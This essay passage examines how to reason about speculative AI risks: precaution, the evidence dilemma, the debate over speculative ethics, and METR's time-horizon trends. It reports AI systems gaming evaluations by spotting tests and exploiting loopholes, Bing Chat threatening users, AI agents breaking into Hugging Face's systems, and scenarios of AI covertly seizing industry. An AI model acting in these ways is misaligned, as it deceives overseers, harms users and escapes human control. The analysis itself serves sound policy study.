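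In other settings, the standard of proof ordinarily depends on which mistake would be worse. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because missing a real one can be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

Price states the principle in words, but a little algebra makes its limits clearer. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction of the risk that some precaution would remove, and *C* the cost of the precaution. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the precaution is worthwhile when

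*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

The probability needed to justify the precaution falls as the loss grows, and as the precaution requires fewer resources or becomes more effective. If *r* is zero, because nothing done today would help, no disaster is large enough to justify the precaution. Price's principle can therefore support work on future AI only if that work has some chance of being useful.

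His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had impaired the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the supplier, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they argued for hours against launching. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official inquiry, found that NASA's management aimed to limit catastrophic failures to 1 launch in 100,000, while the engineers he asked put the risk at about 1 in 100.

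Price argues that a danger to eight billion people calls for a far stricter standard than a danger to seven. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He acknowledges that the Thiokol engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, while scientists who warn about artificial general intelligence are discussing machines that nobody has built.

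In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that estimating the probability of catastrophe from such machines is meaningless, because there are no past data to check the estimate against. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, that risk managers routinely rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He calls the difference between the two cases one of degree, but it is a large one, because engineers can test how a rubber seal behaves in the cold.

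A deeper objection is known as Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fantastic reward. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the offer until even a minuscule chance of payment seems to outweigh the wallet. Anyone who multiplies probabilities by outcomes appears to be open to the same manipulation. In the *Challenger* example, a 1-in-100 chance of losing seven people is an expected loss of 0.07 lives. A chance of only about 1 in 114 billion of losing all eight billion people on Earth gives the same expected loss, and nobody can tell a risk that small from no risk at all.

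Price accepts that the principle would forbid almost anything if people applied it to every imaginable disaster, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. But he considers the objection irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". He cites a 2021 survey of people who already worked on long-term AI risk, who might be expected to give high estimates. The most-cited AI researchers also gave substantial probabilities in Bostrom's survey, although for a wider category of bad outcomes than extinction. His reply therefore answers the charge that the whole concern rests on tiny probabilities, but doesn't establish that the higher estimates are right.

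False alarms also do harm. Sætra and Danaher note that if people exaggerate a risk, reducing it can cost more than the risk itself, and society can lose benefits. An emergency room can accept many false alarms because checking a patient is cheap, but halting a useful technology is expensive. They list four standard responses to a hazard: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. Someone can accept Price's principle, investigate a catastrophic risk thoroughly, and decide to tolerate it for now. The principle is a reason to pay attention to a risk, but justifying any particular law takes a further argument.

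### Premise 4: researchers can say something useful about the period

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that studying the medium term would help people protect against harm in that period and prepare for longer-term effects. It is less clear how much such study can deliver, because AI could progress at very different rates. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or stop before 2030, for example because developers run short of data or energy. They can equally imagine it continuing at its recent rate, or accelerating dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. They illustrate this range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

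A minister could reasonably object that a forecast ranging from stagnation to dramatic acceleration rules out almost nothing. More generally, some people doubt whether ethical work on systems that do not exist can be sound.

Planners can use a range without knowing where in it the truth will fall. They can look for measures that would help in every scenario, such as a system for reporting accidents, and decide in advance what to do if a particular scenario begins to come true. Predictions can also help people decide what to measure. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how early researchers on the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and how this prompted people to check. Those researchers could reason from a known chemical mechanism. For AI, the premise is most convincing where there is a comparable basis for prediction, either a measured trend or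 a failure that experimenters have already produced on a small scale.

### The evidence dilemma

Even people who accept all four premises disagree about when governments should act. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, while evidence about risks takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma central and adds that early measures may even be harmful.

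The problem resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but here the evidence is delayed. Some delay is unavoidable because effects on jobs or elections take years to appear. Developers add to it because they have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves. Testing before release has also become less reliable, since models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests.

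Two statements from 2026 show how quickly an assessment of AI risk can need revisiting. In February, Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, by which they meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Bengio, speaking as co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel, said that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The panel used a lower threshold for losing control, which was that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Because of this difference, and because people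 did eventually stop the attack, the February judgement was not simply wrong, but a legislature that had relied on it would have needed to revisit the question within the year.

The 2025 edition describes ways to ease the dilemma. Companies and governments can agree in advance on specific precautions that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, or require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Both depend on someone deciding beforehand which evidence would count.

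### The case for waiting, and its critics

The dilemma became a public dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit themselves heavily. A later version appeared in the journal *Science* in 2025.

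There is a good case for this position. A restriction burdens developers from the first day, including those whose products would never have hurt anyone, while its benefits depend on the risk being real. If better evidence is likely to arrive soon, and any harm in the meantime is small and repairable, waiting does little damage and allows the eventual rule to be better targeted. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, added that governments should first understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot only repeats dangerous instructions that any search engine would find, restricting chatbots will not make people much safer. Early rules also tend to use crude measures. Several proposals apply to any model whose training exceeded a certain cost or amount of computing power, though neither is a good measure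 of how dangerous the model is.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticized the position, arguing that existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the fault and never published a report on it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model to avoid openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias remains in the associations it makes. Finally, a record of success is weak evidence about a disaster that has not happened before, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth.

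These biases matter as much for AI ethics as for AI safety. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser on technology policy, who said that there "hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination" and saw no problem for policy to solve. People who had spent years documenting such discrimination would disagree. A high standard of evidence can delay action on a present harm as easily as on a future one, particularly when the company responsible holds the data.

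Casper and colleagues also compared the call for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, and pointed out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry affiliations that their article did not disclose. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute its argument. Tobacco companies cast doubt on a large body of evidence about a product that people had smoked for generations, whereas the evidence on some AI risks is thin.

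Casper and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of rule is more useful. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutritional information. Casper and colleagues concede that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process regulation, because such rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including a public register of advanced models, risk assessments by independent outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United Kingdom and the United States one each.

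They expect two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They answer that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and they call the harm of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks. But they did not measure that harm, and an independent assessment costs more than filling in a form. The second objection is that reporting requirements lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers that stricter laws were necessary.

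The two sides agree more than their quarrel suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a register, incident reports and monitoring, though they did not say what regulators should do about them. They also proposed a plan to match possible policies to different future conditions, which is a form of looking ahead. The main remaining disagreement is whether the law should compel companies to produce evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, discussed the evidence dilemma and treated gathering evidence as a complement to other measures, such as encouraging insurance so that companies bear more of the cost of the harm they cause.

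Casper and colleagues describe their measures as neutral about which risks matter, but nobody can collect evidence about everything. Officials who design an incident report have to decide what counts as an incident, and those who set a registration threshold have to guess which models will be worth watching by the time the rule applies.

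## The objection to ethics built on speculation

Before AI became the main example, philosophers had much the same argument about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the atomic and molecular scale. In the early 2000s, enthusiasts expected it to bring immortality and mind-reading machines. Ethicists began to debate who should have access to such things, although nobody knew how to make them.

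### If and then

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that much of this debate depended on a rhetorical trick. A speaker begins with an "if" about a technology that may be possible, then moves to a "then" about a consequence that seems to need attention now, and the listener stops asking whether the "if" is true.

One of his examples concerns life extension. The reasoning has four steps:

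1. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder.
2. The speaker drops the "if" and talks as though the treatment were on its way.
3. Anyone who doubts that the research will succeed now seems to be withholding the treatment.
4. Everyone therefore has a duty to support the research, however remote its success.

Nordmann accepts the first step, but the later steps turn a remote possibility into a present duty without adding any evidence about ageing. He partly constructed the example himself. He quotes the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between saving a life with medicine and saving it by defeating ageing, but he quotes nobody who accuses doubters of murder.

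A second example comes from the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on brain–computer interfaces. According to the minutes, paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002. The minutes added that, at "a similar rate of progress", patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020.

"A similar rate" can mean two things. If the speed rose by the same amount every year, patients would reach about 170 bits, or 22 letters, a minute in 2020. If it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would reach about 1.4 million bits, or nearly 180,000 letters, a minute. People speak at perhaps 800 letters a minute, so neither calculation produces the forecast. Nordmann objected instead that no trend leads from operating a speller by concentration to transmitting thoughts. A thought has meaning, and scientists had not established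 that meanings are physical objects in the brain.

The forecast still proved more accurate than the reasoning behind it. In 2023, two Californian teams reported in *Nature* that brain implants had enabled patients who could no longer speak clearly to produce words by trying to speak, at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the normal speed. The implants picked up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat, so Nordmann's puzzle about thoughts did not arise.

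Nordmann also considered ethical concern a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed mind-reading machines, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes change a patient's movements and mood when switched on. He accepted some projections, such as those about global warming. In that case, he pointed out, people first made sure the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

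The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal, *NanoEthics*, in 2008 that speculation was a red herring. She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, they would leave science without ethical guidance and have to abandon some of their most important projects. She wanted them to concentrate on whatever would do most to promote what is valuable, whether or not it was current or likely. Price later turned much the same principle into a slogan.

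Roache's reply is a convincing argument against banning speculation. But her method requires at least a rough idea of how likely an outcome is and whether preparation would help, and Nordmann complained that ethicists skipped this work. Someone can agree with her about what matters and still think a given scenario is too poorly supported to plan for.

The force of the objection also depends on what the speculation is for. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* distinguishes foundational moral philosophy from applied ethics. A philosopher testing a principle may use an extreme case if the principle is supposed to hold even there, although that assumption needs defending too. An applied ethicist has much less excuse for speculating, and may do harm by diverting attention from urgent issues. For example, Bostrom's paperclip machine is useful for testing ideas about goals,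 but it isn't evidence that anyone will build one.

### Anticipatory ethics

Other philosophers looked for a position between Nordmann's and Roache's. Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment (the study of how new technologies will affect society), accepted speculation as long as the people speculating made clear what kind of knowledge, if any, supported each claim and did not present the result as applied ethics. He preferred to call it explorative philosophy, because it can clarify people's hopes and fears without giving legislators guidance on what to do.

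To meet the first condition, Grunwald separated a picture of the future into its components. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald* quotes part of his list, which includes assumptions that business will continue as usual and ad hoc assumptions made without any knowledge behind them. Once the components are separate, people can examine each one and compare it with the assumptions behind other futures.

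Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, was more willing to forecast. He warned that ethicists could either lose themselves in "idle speculation" or decide they had nothing to say until products appeared. The safer way to avoid both failures is to study features that a technology will have in almost any form. Nuclear engineers knew early on that every reactor design would leave radioactive waste, so ethicists could study the problem of waste before anyone had chosen a design. This approach misses problems specific to a particular product or use, so Brey argued that ethicists should also consult forecasts of future products, or make their own.

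He divided the work into three levels, which were the technology itself, the products that engineers make with it, and how people use those products. We can divide language models the same way. At the first level, a model learns from examples, so its developers cannot list in advance everything it will do, and this will be true of almost any product that contains one. At the second level, a company may sell a chatbot that remembers every conversation, which raises questions of privacy. At the third level, a school may use the chatbot to counsel unhappy teenagers. Claims generally become more useful with each level, but also more likely to be wrong.

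Brey criticised ETICA, a European project on emerging information technologies, for collecting predictions from government papers and academic articles and assuming that together they gave the most reliable view of the future available. Many of those texts used no forecasting method, and ten articles that repeat the same guess are hardly better evidence than one. Brey therefore wanted ethicists to assess each prediction and the method behind it independently. He thought even science fiction could suggest possibilities, provided that experts then examined whether they were feasible.

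### Overpopulation on Mars

Nordmann's objection applies to AI as well as to nanotechnology. One of his examples was the proposal that, if machines become more and more independent, criminal law must change to hold them responsible. But he also suggested that we can recognise reasonable extrapolations by checking whether the scenario is the stated reason for research that somebody is funding now. By that standard, artificial general intelligence is a proper subject for ethics today, because several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, raise money to build it. Ethicists can ask who would benefit and whether people want it, even if they doubt that the companies will succeed. The standard doesn't justify drafting laws for the society that would follow if they did.

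Ng made a more practical objection in 2015, when he compared the dangers of AI to overpopulation on Mars. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote his remark that no one had set foot on the planet, so "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" The word "productively" matters because Ng could have accepted that AI might become dangerous one day and still argued that nobody knew enough to do useful work on it.

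Stuart Russell answered in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived. His version corrects a weakness in Ng's, because colonists would notice Mars slowly filling up, but people who arrived without air would have no time to learn from the mistake. However, it assumes that the journey is under way and that the danger comes at once, and a critic could dispute either assumption.

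The more direct answer to Ng was to do some of the work. Within a year or so, Amodei, Olah and colleagues had described experiments on reward hacking and side effects that researchers could run on ordinary machine-learning systems. The results may not carry over to a superintelligent machine. But Ng's argument was strongest when there was nothing relevant to test, and it has weakened as researchers have gained general-purpose models and agents to experiment on.

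### Probabilities of extinction

Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously try to estimate its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three things that could make such an estimate trustworthy and found that all three were missing.

One way to estimate a risk is from a reference class, a group of similar past cases. A motor insurer can estimate a young driver's risk from the records of thousands of others, but AI has never driven a species extinct, and people can disagree about which other events resemble that. Another way is to use a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid destroy a modern city, but they can calculate an asteroid's orbit from well-tested laws of motion. No comparable theory connects the design of an AI system with the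 end of humanity.

The third is a scored record, which would show whether a forecaster's past probabilities matched what happened. Someone with an excellent record on elections may still have no skill at forecasting extinction. Waiting for the outcome will not help much either, because extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and survival would be only weak evidence for one forecast over another. If one forecaster puts the risk this century at 1% and another at 10%, they give survival probabilities of 99% and 90%, so survival is only 1.1 times as probable on the first forecast as on the second.

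These are good reasons to distrust an exact figure, but they apply to low figures too. An official who says the risk is practically zero has no reference class or tested theory either. Price's appeal to expert judgement explains why people keep making such estimates, but it does not make them accurate.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 10%. A cheap precaution that would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.01% is justified across the whole range, so a government can adopt it without deciding which expert is right. Halting an entire industry might be worthwhile only above 5%. That decision would depend on a number nobody can check, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully to it.

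### A chain of five steps

Many warnings about AI depend on several things happening in turn. Grunwald lists long chains of effects among the particular problems of knowledge in technology assessment, and a little arithmetic shows why. Consider a prediction that an AI agent will cause a major power cut within ten years:

1. Agents become able to carry out a long hacking operation without help.
2. Someone runs such an agent without effective safeguards.
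3. The agent gets into the control systems of a power grid.
4. The grid's operators fail to stop it in time.
5. The power stays off for more than a week.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of happening once the steps before it have happened. The probability of the whole chain is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

The power cut is unlikely even though each step leading to it is likely. Someone who goes straight from "agents might be able to do this" to "we must prepare for the power cut" is treating 33% as if it were 100%. The overall probability falls to 17% if each step is given 70%, and rises to 59% if each is given 90%, so experts who differ by ten percentage points on each step can reach very different overall probabilities.

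The multiplication is correct only if each 80% takes the earlier steps into account. People often estimate the steps separately, and then it matters whether the steps have a common cause. For example, say there is a 70% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each step has a 95% chance, and a 30% chance that it is slow, in which case each has a 45% chance. Taken separately, every step still has a probability of 80%, because 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80. If nothing else links the steps, the probability of the chain is now

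0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.55, or about 55%.

Only the connection between the steps has changed. If each of five steps has an estimated probability of 80% and we know nothing about how they are connected, the probability that all five happen could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

There may also be other routes to a blackout. A criminal gang could direct the agent, or an agent could disable the grid by accident while pursuing something else. If there were three independent routes, each with a 33% chance of causing a blackout, the probability that at least one did so would be 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or about 70%. The probability would be lower if the routes all depended on fast progress, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

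This kind of calculation is therefore easy to abuse. A sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into more and more steps and ignoring the other routes to it, while an alarmist can make it look likely by listing a dozen routes and leaving out half the steps in each. The total probability deserves less trust than the list of routes and steps, which at least lets other people see what the forecaster has assumed.

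An essay in Breakthrough Journal, published after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, gives an example from a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The essay's two authors have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic environmentalism and claim no expertise in AI. By their account, RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They ask why an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could not also build more warheads. Their question does not settle whether either scenario is possible, but it points out that RAND apparently assumed a secret takeover of industry in the greenhouse gas scenario and not in the nuclear one.

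### Tests for a usable projection

These disputes suggest four tests. The aim is that other people should be able to check a projection well before the harm it describes.

- A mechanism: the forecaster explains what would cause the change. Nordmann noted that people often treat whatever the laws of nature permit as something engineers can build, and a stated mechanism makes that confusion easier to spot.
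- Intermediate signs: some part of the projection should become visible early. In the blackout example, once agents can carry out the hacking operation, four steps remain and the probability rises from 33% to 41%. If they still cannot do it after several years, the forecaster should lower the estimate.
- A date: without one, a prediction can never be late. Brey's ideal forecast was a "systematic timed prediction" of future products and uses.
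- A failure condition: the forecaster says in advance what result would show that the projection was wrong. This also makes it possible to build up the scored record that extinction estimates lack.

A claim about programming agents can pass all four. Bengio and colleagues reported that by late 2025, the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete had at least tripled in length within a year, to about half an hour. At the same rate, the length would reach about four and a half hours after two more years, so a cautious forecaster could have predicted at least four hours by the end of 2027. The forecaster would need to define "reliably" with a number, such as eight successes in ten.

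The claim that fails comes from a 2006 essay by Bostrom, which Nordmann quotes. Bostrom argued that anyone who describes the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption", so it is important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within 50 years.

| Test | Programming agents by the end of 2027 | Intelligent machines within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Developers add computing power and train agents on code that a computer can check automatically | None in the passage, which starts from the lack of proof that such machines are impossible |
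| Intermediate signs | Tasks of about an hour and a half by the end of 2026 | None |
| Date | The end of 2027 | About 2056 |
| Failure condition | Tasks still under an hour at the end of 2026, or under four hours a year later | Only the arrival of the deadline |

Nordmann unfairly accused Bostrom of treating an uncertain outcome as though it were as likely as not. In the passage, Bostrom asks only that people consider the possibility. Bostrom may turn out to be right, and AI has advanced enormously since he wrote. But in 2006 an official could not have used his argument to decide what to prepare or when to stop preparing.

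If people had applied the tests strictly in 2006, they would therefore have turned away almost everyone who wanted to prepare for advanced AI, at a time when the technology was young and, on Collingridge's reasoning, easiest to change. It makes more sense to use the tests to decide how much a claim can justify. A claim that fails may still deserve a few researchers to look for a mechanism or an early sign, but large budgets and binding rules need a claim that other people can check. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which draws mainly on computing, similarly defends speculation as a way to raise questions that might otherwise go unasked.

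A projection can pass the tests and still be false or unimportant. An agent that can program for four hours might do useful work, break into a hospital's computer systems or sit unused, and each outcome requires its own chain of steps.

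## How AI progress is extrapolated

The forecast about programming agents extended a measured trend, which is the simplest method of extrapolation. Forecasters can also survey experts, write a dated scenario, or model what goes into AI, such as computing power. The trend they cite most is METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

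### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks produce a percentage, and a rise from 60% to 80% on one set of questions is hard to compare with a rise on another. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted a unit that would suit both weak and strong models, and chose the time a task takes a person. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that can all be scored automatically. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One of middling length, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, takes about an hour. Several take eight hours or more.

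METR then paid professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, to try the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four is a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the length of another 21 tasks themselves. AI agents attempted each task about eight times.

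For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

The function σ converts any number into a probability and converts zero into 50%. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the same formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

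*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so if the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, *β* is about 0.86. OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, and on this curve it would succeed at 80% of 22-minute tasks. A business that needed 95% success could give it only tasks shorter than four minutes. The four-minute figure is rough because METR had too few tasks to measure such high success rates with confidence.

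METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. People often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

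### The measured trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found exponential growth. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. By early 2025 the best models managed one to two hours, and the doubling time over the whole period was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Anyone who expects this to continue can use the formula

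*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time since then and *d* is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues used the trend to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The table combines its estimates with those for two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 (estimate from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) and Claude Mythos Preview (estimate from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*).

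| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

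The doubling time depends on the start date of the trend line. In the January version, it was 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks, because the old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024. Changing the tasks alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%.

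The slope of METR's time horizon trend is fairly reliable for a given stretch of years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would bias the slope by making long tasks appear shorter than they are.

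*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and finds that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. But growth did not slow afterwards. The time horizon rose from 1 hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every three to four months.

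By then METR was running short of long tasks. Metavert, relaying a report in The Decoder, says that 5 of the 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It therefore labels every measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and the figure for Mythos Preview is a minimum. An agent that can do almost every task in the test might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200 hours.

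METR's answer to this is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the changes. METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. It also added tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on code because a computer can check the answer, but there is no such check for a good research idea.

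### Five and ten years ahead

Small differences in the doubling time have a much larger effect over ten years than over one. The next table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and applies the formula with doubling times of seven and four months. Seven months fits METR's whole series since 2019, and four months lies between its figures for models since 2023 and since 2024.

| Time from February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
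|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39 hours | 96 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 129 hours | 768 hours | 5.9 |
| 5 years | 4,600 hours | 393,000 hours | 86 |
| 10 years | 1.7 million hours | 12.9 billion hours | 7,400 |

If a working year has 2,000 hours, the five-year figures are 2.3 and nearly 200 working years. The 86-fold gap comes only from the difference in doubling time. Over ten years, the gap is 86 × 86, or about 7,400-fold.

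The table is an illustration, not a forecast. The larger numbers may be meaningless, because METR defines a task as one coherent piece of work that people cannot easily split up, and it is hard to think of one that would take a single programmer 200 years, let alone several million. A more cautious reader would conclude that the formula becomes useless somewhere between the second and fourth rows.

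The same uncertainty looks much smaller when we forecast the date AI will reach a given horizon. Starting from 12 hours, a horizon of one working year is 7.4 doublings away. AI would reach it in the summer of 2028 with a four-month doubling time and in mid-2030 with a seven-month one. A government that wants to know when to have a safeguard ready therefore faces a gap of about two years, rather than the 86-fold gap in forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2031. Errors in the starting value also have a limited effect on dates. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range, but that moves a date by only 15 to 25 months.

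These extrapolations assume that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the doublings would take 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … months. The sum never exceeds 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite in under six years. An AI that could do any task a person can would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no longest task it could do. Growth could also level off in an S-shaped curve. METR reports that a steady exponential fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, and it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so the data cannot show where a ceiling might be.

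### Modelling inputs

Extending a line through past results does not explain why they improved, so forecasters cannot tell from it when the cause is about to run out. Input models are meant to address this. The forecaster estimates how fast an input is growing, uses past AI systems to estimate how performance depends on that input, and combines the two. This method assumes that the input can keep growing and that the relationship will still hold for much larger systems.

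Forecasts of AI progress usually extrapolate from computing power. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who found that the computing power used to train AI had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Five more years at that rate would have multiplied it by about 205,000. At constant prices, a training run that cost $1 million would then have cost $205 billion. Chips get cheaper, and better algorithms get more out of the same chip, but projected costs can still show that a trend is unsustainable before growth starts to slow.

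Input models can also give a date for something that has no trend yet. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared AI training with the human brain to estimate how much computing power a transformative system would need, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. Her central date was around 2050. The budget projection rested on data, but the comparison with the brain was far less certain, and plausible versions of it gave computing requirements that differed by many powers of ten.

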